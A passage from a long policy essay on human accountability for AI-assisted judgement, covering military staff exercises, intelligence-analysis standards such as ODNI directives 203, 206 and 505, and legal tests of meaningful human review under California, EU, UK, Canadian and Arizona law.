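A language model breaks the connection between a finished order and the thought behind it. It can write a perfectly formatted ford order in under a minute, whether or not anyone has thought about the bridge. If an officer submits the draft unread, the commander can't tell from the page that it isn't completed staff work. One remedy is to add two sentences, one giving the best rejected option and the other giving the fact that would change the recommendation. For the ford, they might read "Attack the bridge" and "The vehicles are leaving".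 This departs from Lerch's rule about comment and takes perhaps twenty seconds of the commander's time.

### Language models on the staff

The Pentagon made such tools widely available in December 2025 by opening GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. How officers use the answers is easier to observe in exercises than to infer from the number of people with access.

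In July 2025, Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined how AI agents might change military staffs. They compared three ways of organising a staff around agents, using scenarios of a Chinese campaign against Taiwan, and favoured a design in which people and agents continually revise the plan together. Their preference for this design does not establish whether the officers working in it would notice bad advice.

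Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, are sceptical of reorganising staffs this way, and describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system. In the first, where Donovan ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, officers on a course for senior army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start because of problems in earlier experiments, but the team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The team realised this about thirty minutes into play, but one member still objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

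This resembles the automation bias in the reviewer experiments, except that the officers found the error themselves. The problem was that they had already built their thinking around the plan. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report how a team without Donovan fared, so an unaided team might have made an equally bad first plan and defended it just as stubbornly.

In the second exercise, student strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the system's first suggestion, so they were not just copying it. But neither the students nor the system mentioned Taiwan, which was not in the scenario, and the lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about a problem with no precedent.

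That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Taiwan comes up constantly in writing about conflict between China and the United States, so leaving it out can't show that a model is unable to handle something unprecedented. The students missed it too, and nobody concludes that they are incapable of abduction. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well have raised Taiwan unprompted. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. The exercise does support the more modest conclusion that a staff can't count on a model to raise a consideration everyone has forgotten.

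### Why a model's advice needs a sponsor

A model that drafts options and recommends one is doing part of a staff officer's job. The commander can question its recommendation, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced that recommendation, and it may simply reverse itself when pressed. People also rationalise, and junior officers give way to generals. But an officer's career depends on her judgement. If her estimates keep turning out wrong, the commander can stop listening to her, block her promotion or remove her. An army can withdraw a bad model, but that prospect doesn't give the model a stake in being right.

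Recorded dissent doesn't transfer well to AI models either. A staff could easily have a model write an objection to every order, and some of the objections would be useful. But the same model would argue the opposite case just as fluently if asked, so its objections would carry less weight than a chief of staff's entry in the war diary, which was rare and which he would have to defend if events proved him wrong.

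A model's advice needs an officer who adopts it as her own and answers for it. Wilcox and Metcalf come close to this when they write that "the person, not the machine, will brief the plan and own the consequences". They advise officers to stop using the tool whenever it starts to erode their understanding of the plan. They followed a version of this rule in preparing their own article, for which they used ChatGPT and Gemini. They state that they checked the content and take full responsibility for it.

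Sponsorship has to come before the decision. In the bridge example, the sponsor would read the patrol's report, check the fuel and be able to tell the commander why she believed the vehicles were guarding the bridge. Lerch offers a useful test, which is whether she would stake her reputation on the paper. She becomes a moral crumple zone if her name is on the order but she has had four minutes and no access to the report.

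A harder case is good advice that nobody can explain. Wilcox and Metcalf cite speculation that commanders will end up carrying out effective machine-made strategies that no human understands. A sponsor could not explain why such a plan was right. As with the hospital that had no cancer expert, she could answer only for the decision to trust the system, and she would need evidence of how it had performed to do so.

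### Testing a model and testing an officer

Models have an advantage over officers because they can be tested many times on the same problem. An army could give a model the river problem 1,000 times, in slightly different versions, and count how often it left out the fuel. If it did so in 30 runs, the error rate would be about 3%, though allowing for chance, the true rate for such problems could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 4%. The testers could then change a single fact, say from twelve vehicles to six, and see whether the recommendation changed when it should. No general has ever known a chief of staff's error rate to within a percentage point or so, because an officer could not take this test. She would remember the first version when she saw the second, and would be exhausted long before the thousandth.

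Armies have tried to test their advisers. In the small German army between the wars, about 300 lieutenants a year sat an examination that could lead to staff training, and 36 were selected in 1932. According to Westphal, they wrote a code number instead of a name on their papers so that examiners could not favour anyone. But the regimental commander's recommendation, which covered character as well as ability, counted for more than the score. The army evidently thought it could test by examination whether a man could solve a tactical problem, but not whether he would work well with a general.

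Repeated testing of a model has a similar limit, because the results hold only for problems like those in the test. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend trying to break models in training before using them for real plans, but they stress that war produces situations with little precedent. If the supplier updates the model, the army has to run the tests again. Testers also look only for failures they have thought of, so a team that had forgotten about Taiwan would not have tested whether the model's output accounted for it.

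Human staffs also risk sharing blind spots. The German general staff trained its officers to apply the same principles so that any of them could take over another's work. If every headquarters uses the same model, their AI advisers will be more alike than any academy could make human officers, and a mistake that one staff misses may be repeated in all the others.

Knowing that the model has a 3% error rate would still be very useful to the sponsor. She would know to check the fuel every time and might be justified in trusting the model with routine timetables, but she couldn't use the error rate to work out why twelve vehicles were waiting beside a bridge.

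## How intelligence services assign and record judgement

The intelligence officer in the river example concluded that the vehicles at the bridge were "probably" guarding it. Before relying on that, her commander needs to know how likely the officer means by "probably", what the patrol saw and what the officer assumed. Intelligence services have detailed rules for recording this, and they adopted many of them after serious failures.

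### Who collects, who interprets and who decides

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, describes British intelligence work as a cycle. Officials say what they need to know, agencies collect information, analysts work out what it means, and decision-makers receive the finished assessment. American accounts often add a processing stage before analysis, in which specialists decode messages, translate recordings or prepare images. The stages overlap in practice.

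Analysts don't normally recommend a policy. The worry is that someone who wants a particular policy will start to read the evidence in its favour. An analyst may tell a minister that a country is likely to invade its neighbour, but the minister decides whether to send troops. Armies are less strict, since the same staff interprets a patrol's report and recommends a plan.

*AI and Expertise*, a September 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. A policymaker can't sit in on a foreign government's meetings, so she delegates both the observing and the interpreting. On this view, an analyst who has a model read 10,000 intercepted messages and pick out forty is delegating part of the job again. Hughes and colleagues argue that the analysts who write the assessment must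 put any AI output in context and explain its limits, whether that output was introduced during collection or later.

### Answering for a photograph

Interpreting a machine's record was a specialist job long before AI. During the Second World War, interpreters at RAF Medmenham in England studied overlapping aerial photographs through a stereoscope, which made objects stand out in three dimensions. They reported urgent changes within hours and left questions that needed longer study to specialist sections. In late 1943 Constance Babington Smith, who ran the aircraft section, found a tiny aircraft on a ramp at Peenemünde in Germany. This helped the British work out that similar ramps in northern France were for launching flying bombs.

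In the best-known case, on 15 October 1962, interpreters in Washington examined photographs of Cuba that a U-2 spy plane had taken the day before. They measured some long objects and compared them with known Soviet missiles. The next morning Arthur Lundahl, who ran the interpretation centre, showed the pictures to President Kennedy. When Kennedy asked how he knew this was a medium-range missile, Lundahl said he could tell from its length. Sidney Graybeal, a CIA missile expert, said he and his colleagues had looked hard for signs of nuclear warheads and found none.

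Warheads had already reached Cuba, but Graybeal had reported only that the photographs showed no sign of them. This was true, and it left Kennedy free to assume they were there. An image-recognition model might label the object in the photographs "ballistic missile, 0.94", but Kennedy would still have needed someone who could point to the object's length and who knew what the photographs could not show.

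### What "serious possibility" meant

In 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the office's leaders, what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had supposed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

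Kent published a remedy in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. He gave each of a few phrases a numerical range, so that "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Many colleagues disliked this, and Kent called them poets and people like himself mathematicians.

Numerical probabilities make it possible to check an analyst's record, though not a single forecast. If she calls 100 events 75% likely and only 40 of them happen, she is overconfident. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts this way and found them accurate and, if anything, underconfident.

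### Israel's surprise in 1973

By 1973 Israeli military intelligence held a theory, known as "the concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Analysts therefore read the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise. They still thought war unlikely on 5 October, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked.

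Analysts had some evidence for the theory, but it was an assumption, and they used it to explain away new facts they should have tested it against. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command's intelligence branch, wrote two papers that week arguing that the exercise could be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on.

The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, criticised several intelligence officers by name and recommended removing the head of military intelligence and the army's chief of staff. It largely cleared the prime minister and the defence minister, which angered many Israelis. Because ministers had depended on a single assessment, the commission also wanted the foreign ministry and the foreign intelligence service, Mossad, to do more of their own research. Military intelligence set up a small "devil's advocate" department to argue against the prevailing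 view.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated in a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's key judgements either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. One fault was "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. If a conclusion depends on three independent judgements, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%. Hughes and colleagues warn of a similar problem when one AI model's output becomes another's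 input.

Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from a defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. The case that it had chemical weapons relied partly on satellite images of tanker trucks at suspect sites. A presidential commission found in 2005 that analysts had taken more frequent sightings of the trucks to mean more activity, when the United States had also been photographing the sites more often. That conclusion would have been unsound even if the interpreters had identified every truck correctly.

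The estimate recorded dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and from Energy Department experts, who doubted that some aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium. Like a German chief of staff's entry in the war diary, this record let later inquiries see who had disagreed and why. The unclassified version left out the State Department's dissent and many of the phrases, such as "we judge", that marked a statement as an opinion, so the public could not see the disagreement in the same way.

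In 2004, Congress responded to the estimate and to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a reform law. The law created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to coordinate the agencies. According to ODNI, the law also required the office to assign responsibility for the quality of finished intelligence to "an individual or entity".

Britain's Butler Review of 2004 found similar faults. According to Hughes and colleagues, it concluded that several judgements by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, did not reflect how limited the evidence was. It called for a clear division between confirmed facts, interpretation and speculation. The government then created a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment to set standards. In 2016, the Chilcot Inquiry said that decision-makers must also understand how strong the evidence is.

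### Directives 203 and 206

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) revised the standards that the office first issued in 2007. Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms, and the directive strongly encourages them not to mix the two.

| Probability | One set | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
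| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

In the earlier benefits example, about 30% of the claims marked "high risk" were wrong. An intelligence analyst would have to write that such a claim is "unlikely" to be wrong.

Analysts can also give a confidence level, usually high, moderate or low, for the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Two analysts might each see a roughly even chance of a coup, one because well-placed sources disagree and the other because she has no sources. One new report could completely change the second analyst's estimate. Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers were confusing the two.

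The distinction between probability and confidence is harder to apply than it looks. It developed slowly, according to National Intelligence University (2024), a paper written in 2019. Kent's essay did not discuss confidence, and the 2002 Iraq estimate gave confidence levels without explaining them. The paper argues that probability and confidence are distinct but related, because the same evidence bears on both. For instance, it would make no sense to call an invasion almost certain while reporting low confidence in that judgement. Agencies disagreed about what besides source quality should count towards confidence, and analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. The paper seriously considers abandoning confidence levels.

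Directive 203 also requires analysts to separate what they know from what they assume, and to explain how their judgement would change if an important assumption proved wrong. They must assess plausible alternatives, explain any change from earlier assessments, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. An analytic ombudsman hears complaints about bias or political pressure. If Israeli analysts had followed these rules in 1973, their reports would have presented "Egypt will not attack without long-range aircraft" as an assumption that readers could question.

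ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires analysts to add a numbered note wherever a judgement depends on a source. They describe anything that affects the source's reliability, such as age, access or a motive to deceive, and the directive encourages a summary of how strong the sources are as a whole. The note should point to the most original usable source, so an analyst who reads an AI summary of an intercepted call should normally cite the report of the call. If a source such as a chat transcript could disappear, the agency must generally keep a record of it for at least a year. The rules apply only to types of report that agencies have designated. In an emergency, an analyst can send the report first and supply the sources within 30 days.

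### Rewriting an AI statement

Suppose a model that scans satellite images reports "Missile shipment at northern port (0.91)". An analyst could rewrite it like this:

> The large vehicles at the northern port on 3 May are likely missile transporters. An image-recognition model marked six of them on one commercial satellite image, and about 70% of its past marks at ports proved correct. An analyst identified four by their length and wheel spacing, but cloud hid the other two. There is a roughly even chance that a missile shipment is under way. We assume that the vehicles are carrying missiles, which the image cannot show. If they are empty, a shipment is unlikely. The port also hosted a missile exercise last May, and another exercise would explain the vehicles equally well. We have low confidence in the judgement about a shipment because it rests on one image and we have no reporting on any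 ship's orders. Evidence of loading at the quay would strengthen that judgement. Naval analysts disagree and think an exercise is very likely. An AI model substantially influenced this assessment. J. Marsh, northern desk.

The 0.91 was removed because it was the model's own score for the label, and the model's record at ports is a better guide. The model had also inferred a shipment from the vehicles, and the analyst found much less support for the shipment than for the vehicles. A reader can now question Marsh about the wheel spacing, the exercise or the naval analysts' view, and check later whether a ship sailed.

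Marsh could not write 150 words about every mark on every image, but would need to do so only for the few that reach a decision-maker. A bigger problem, as with completed staff work, is that a language model could write the whole paragraph, including the naval analysts' objection, without anyone looking at the image. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in the CIA's journal, warns that language models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may give these too much weight because they sound authoritative.

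The finished paragraph also leaves out most of the thinking behind it. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that usually only the analyst knows which hypotheses were rejected and which sources were doubted, and that AI tools now make it practical to record each step. Such a record would help a later inquiry, as long as it showed the analyst's own reasoning and not an account a model wrote afterwards.

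### Errors after the reforms

Israel was surprised again on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained the group's attack plan more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched it, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The devil's advocate department still existed. A senior officer read the analyst's written objection, so her warning got further than Siman-Tov's, but it had no more effect.

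American agencies correctly warned in early 2022 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but many officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. An analyst who follows every rule can still be wrong, though clear wording and good sourcing make a mistake easier to find and attribute.

The effect of rules about objectivity also depends on who enforces them. CIA (2026) announced in February that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports for failing standards of tradecraft and political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified the reports. If the board was right, the agency's own review had passed 19 substandard reports. But presidents choose the board's members, so its judgement could itself be political. A reader would have to examine the reports to know whether the agency's review or the board's judgement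 was at fault.

Agencies must also work together for their disagreements to appear side by side. In a news report reproduced in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, officials said that in 2025 the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates. The CIA has since resumed some of this work, and its spokesperson says it participates fully.

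### Directive 505 on AI

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Directive 505, 17 January 2025) states that intelligence staff "remain responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI. They must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace an AI finding when appropriate. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless operational needs, security or the protection of sources prevents it.

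The directive also gives analysts some help in meeting that responsibility by requiring agencies to keep testing their systems for unexpected changes in performance, audit them periodically, and have a process for identifying who is accountable for inaccurate outputs. Where relevant, agencies must design AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. But most of the rules do not cover free public tools that staff use on the same terms as everyone else. The word "staff" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the analyst, her editor or the manager who released the report.

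Directive 505 took its minimum risk practices partly from a Biden administration memorandum, NSM-25. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a new memorandum rescinded and replaced NSM-25 that June. This does not by itself cancel Directive 505, but it removes a document the directive relies on. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* summarises the new memorandum's accountability section, which bars the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping up with privacy and civil liberties rules. These provisions do not establish who is responsible for a mistaken assessment.

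### Telling decision-makers about AI

Directive 505 normally requires disclosure, but officials may not know what to do with the information disclosed. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned Hughes and colleagues to study this in 2023. The researchers spoke to 30 analysts and officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a simulated threat to an election, using invented outputs from a plausible machine-learning system.

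The officials questioned the AI material much more closely than they would question other intelligence. They were more willing to believe that AI could detect an event than that it could explain the cause. They would not take high-stakes action on AI evidence alone, and wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret. This looks like the opposite of automation bias, but the officials knew that researchers were watching them and that the exercise was about AI, so they may have been more careful than usual. The exercise took place in January 2024, and officials who have since used chatbots every day might be more trusting.

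Most participants thought that a finished assessment usually needs to include little more about AI than the fact that it was used. The analyst remains responsible for checking the system's error rates and allowing for them in her judgement. Too much detail about a tool could lead a minister to give its output extra weight. But if the conclusion would not hold without the AI output, the minister has good reason to know that. The researchers recommended formal guidance on when to disclose AI use, further technical detail on request, and optional briefings before major decisions.

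They also proposed simplifying the technical detail by reducing a model's various error measures to its accuracy and its consistency over time. Analysts would then combine these into one rating that feeds into the usual probability and confidence language. A minister could read this quickly, but a single rating can hide an important weakness. For example, a model might be accurate and consistent overall but poor at identifying vehicles under cloud, so the analyst would need the original figures on a cloudy day.

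### The CIA's AI-written report

On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency had more than 300 AI projects that year. Ellis said that AI "coworkers" would help to draft key judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but would not do analysts' thinking for them. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

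Other outlets described the report in stronger terms than Defense One's account of the speech. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said it was written with no human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called it "fully autonomous" and added Ellis's assurance that humans will keep making the important decisions. A report that a model wrote and an officer then checked would fit Ellis's announcement, but not Semafor's description.

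If an officer checked the sources, agreed with the judgements and approved the report, she can answer for it much as Marsh can. If nobody did, Directive 505 still makes CIA staff accountable, but no one could explain why the report called an event "likely" rather than "very likely".

Directive 206 has a gap in its coverage of unreviewed reports. ODNI defines a disseminated analytic product as one that an agency's analysts created, that the agency "reviewed or validated", and that it sent to outside readers. Read literally, this definition excludes a report that nobody reviewed, so the sourcing rules would not apply to the kind of report that needs them most. The agency could argue that it had validated the system instead of the report. In that case, as in the cancer-detection example, the official who approved the system would answer only for the decision to trust it.

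How much human judgement a report needs also depends on its purpose. An automatic summary of shipping movements needs less than an assessment of whether a government will fall, and it is unclear from the accounts of Ellis's speech which of these the CIA's report resembled. The agency does not intend to wait until such questions are settled. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that Ratcliffe said the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" to new technology. An agency could accept some risk and still put an officer's name on each report before releasing it, provided the officer has had time to read the sources.

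## Legal tests of meaningful human review

Intelligence directives bind only the agencies' own staff. For banks, employers, insurers and welfare departments, the duties of someone who reviews an AI output come mainly from data protection, AI and insurance law. In California, the UK and the European Union's data protection law, a person's involvement can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, so a company in California can reduce its duties by adding a reviewer. The EU's AI Act, Canada's federal directive and several American insurance laws require the organisation to provide a competent person. In Arizona, for example, a health insurer breaks the law if it refuses certain claims without a human reviewer.

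### California's three-part test

Under California's consumer privacy law, the California Privacy Protection Agency regulates how businesses use "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a loan, a home, a job or medical care. Under its rules, a tool counts as such technology only if the business uses it to replace human decision-making, or uses its output to decide "without human involvement".

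Under the official test of human involvement, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision", review and analyse that output along with "any other information that is relevant", and "have the authority to make or change the decision" based on that analysis. If the reviewer does not meet all three requirements, the decision counts as automated.

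The business must then tell people about the tool in advance, let them opt out of it, and explain on request how the tool processed their information and how the result affected the decision. The business can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, that reviewer has to meet similar conditions and consider whatever the applicant sends in support of the appeal. Narrower exceptions apply to some hiring, admissions and work-allocation decisions.

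The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's page on *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. A business that already uses automated decision-making technology has until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions, and one that starts later must comply from its first use, according to The National Law Review's *The CCPA and Automated Decision-Making Technologies (ADMT)* (2025).

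Of the five conditions for fairly holding someone responsible for their reading of an output, the Californian text covers knowledge, access to evidence and authority, but doesn't mention time. During the consultation, critics asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to require "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency declined, replying in *FSOR Appendix B* that analysing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". It also rejected other commenters' request that reviewers analyse outputs only "when appropriate".

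Under the agency's interpretation, an officer who confirms a refusal in forty seconds has probably not provided human involvement. But the agency gave this interpretation in a reply to a comment, not in the regulation, and a court might read "analyze" less strictly. The rules also don't require the reviewer to explain to anyone how she interpreted the output.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

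The AI Act splits responsibility between the provider that builds a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, "correctly interpret" its output, override that output in a particular case and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

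The two duties depend on each other. A loan officer can't interpret a score correctly if the provider never explained what it measures, and a good explanation doesn't help if the lender gives the work to someone untrained. This matters for the many firms in the Bank of England's survey that relied on suppliers' assurances about their most important systems.

The Act sets looser requirements for individual cases. "Support" could include enough time, but neither article makes that explicit. Nor does either generally require a person to look at each output before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. A lender using credit scoring might argue that it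 needs only a trained supervisor who watches overall results and can intervene.

High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for public benefits, and screening job applicants. The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Articles 14 and 26 now apply as follows.

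| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, benefits and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities that were in use before the relevant date | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already in use by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to assign a competent overseer under Article 26.

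The Omnibus also softened the general AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to "support the development" of it. The stated reason was to reduce the burden on companies, particularly small ones. The competence requirement in Article 26 remains for high-risk systems, but it does not apply until December 2027. Until then, the general duty does little to guarantee that a loan officer knows what a score means.

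### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so it already governs decisions that the AI Act will cover later. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

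Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that a company can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These conditions closely resemble California's.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in December 2023. A lender had refused a German applicant a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret and maintained that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

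Had the court accepted that argument, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The lender, which made the decision, could not have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases.

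The ruling focuses on how far the score determined the outcome. A lender whose officers are well trained and have full authority could still draw strongly on a score if those officers almost never lend to someone with a low one. The court didn't specify how much reliance is too much, or consider an officer who examines each file thoroughly and usually reaches the same answer as the score. A lender could reasonably argue that such an officer agrees with the score without relying on it.

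In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a woman had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of how the company had actually used her data. Giving her only a formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides what she can see.

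### The UK's 2025 reform

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This allows an argument like the one in SCHUFA, although that ruling came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts.

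The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful, so the test could become stricter or looser without another Act of Parliament.

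The data protection regulator's guidance on AI gives the best account of what British reviewers should do. Their involvement must be active and more than token. They should weigh and interpret the AI's recommendation, consider all the available input data and other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The regulator wrote this guidance for the old Article 22 and has been revising it for the new law.

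The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) says its staff decide every claim that the Universal Credit model selects. If so, the selection alone probably doesn't trigger the safeguards for automated decisions. The department's position would be weaker if staff suspended payments mainly because the model had selected the claim.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments, not private lenders. It applies to technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so a department can't avoid the directive by adding a human reviewer.

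Departments place each system on one of four levels according to its likely effect on people. At the two lower levels, where the effects are small or moderate and generally reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also train staff well enough to review, explain and oversee the system.

This reserves scarce reviewing time for the decisions that could do the most damage. But the directive doesn't specify what the official must examine, so a "final decision" could be an hour's study of a file or a single click. Few impact assessments are published, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a system is on the right level.

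### State laws on insurance denials

California's privacy agency removed insurance from its list of significant decisions, so people whose insurers refuse to pay for treatment have to rely on other laws. Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal that depends on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

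That would rule out a physician who simply signs whatever a tool like nH Predict produces. It is less clear whether it would rule out one who reads a two-line summary and adopts the predicted discharge date, because she could say she relied on two sources.

Other states have tried to limit the tool's influence more directly. California's SB 1120, in effect since 2025, doesn't allow an insurer's AI tool to base its decisions solely on a group dataset. This addresses the central problem with treating the average stay as a prediction of when a particular patient will recover. The law also leaves decisions about medical necessity to a qualified clinician. Texas forbids firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", which is stricter than Arizona's "solely". But these laws would generally not have helped the patients suing UnitedHealth,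 because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

In 1997 the Arizona Court of Appeals held that the state's medical board could investigate an insurer's medical director for refusing to approve surgery, because the refusal was a medical decision. Under Arizona law, unlike the general AI and privacy laws, the person who interprets a case may therefore have to justify her interpretation to a body that can discipline her.

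| Law | Knowledge | Evidence | Time | Authority | Who can question the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules | Must know how to interpret the output | Other relevant information | Only in the agency's interpretation | To make or change the decision | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | Competence and training | Not specified | Possibly, as "support" | To override or stop | Not specified |
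| GDPR, with guidelines | Competence | All relevant data | Not specified | To change the decision | Not specified |
| UK law, with guidance | Competence | All available input data and other factors | Not specified | To reject the recommendation | Not specified |
| Canada, higher levels | Training | Not specified | Not specified | To make the final decision | Not specified |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical qualification | Individual review of the case | Not specified | Independent judgement | Medical board |

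All of these laws make an organisation answerable, usually to a regulator, which is different from making the reviewer explain to a manager or tribunal why she read the score as she did. None of the laws sets a minimum review time, understandably, since ten minutes might be ample for a phone contract but far too little for a nursing-home stay. An employer can therefore meet every written condition and still set a quota that makes proper review impossible, unless a regulator or court infers a time requirement.

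### One loan refusal under two laws

Suppose a self-employed florist applies for a loan of 20,000 dollars or euros to buy a delivery van. An outside company gives her a score of 540, and the lender's guidance recommends refusing anyone below 600. A trained loan officer spends 25 minutes on her accounts. He could approve the loan but refuses it. The lender's records show that its officers refused 97 of the last 100 applicants who scored below 600.

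(The loan is for her business because California's privacy law exempts information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of what lenders hold on personal borrowers. A separate exemption covers some credit reports, and the example assumes that it doesn't apply.)

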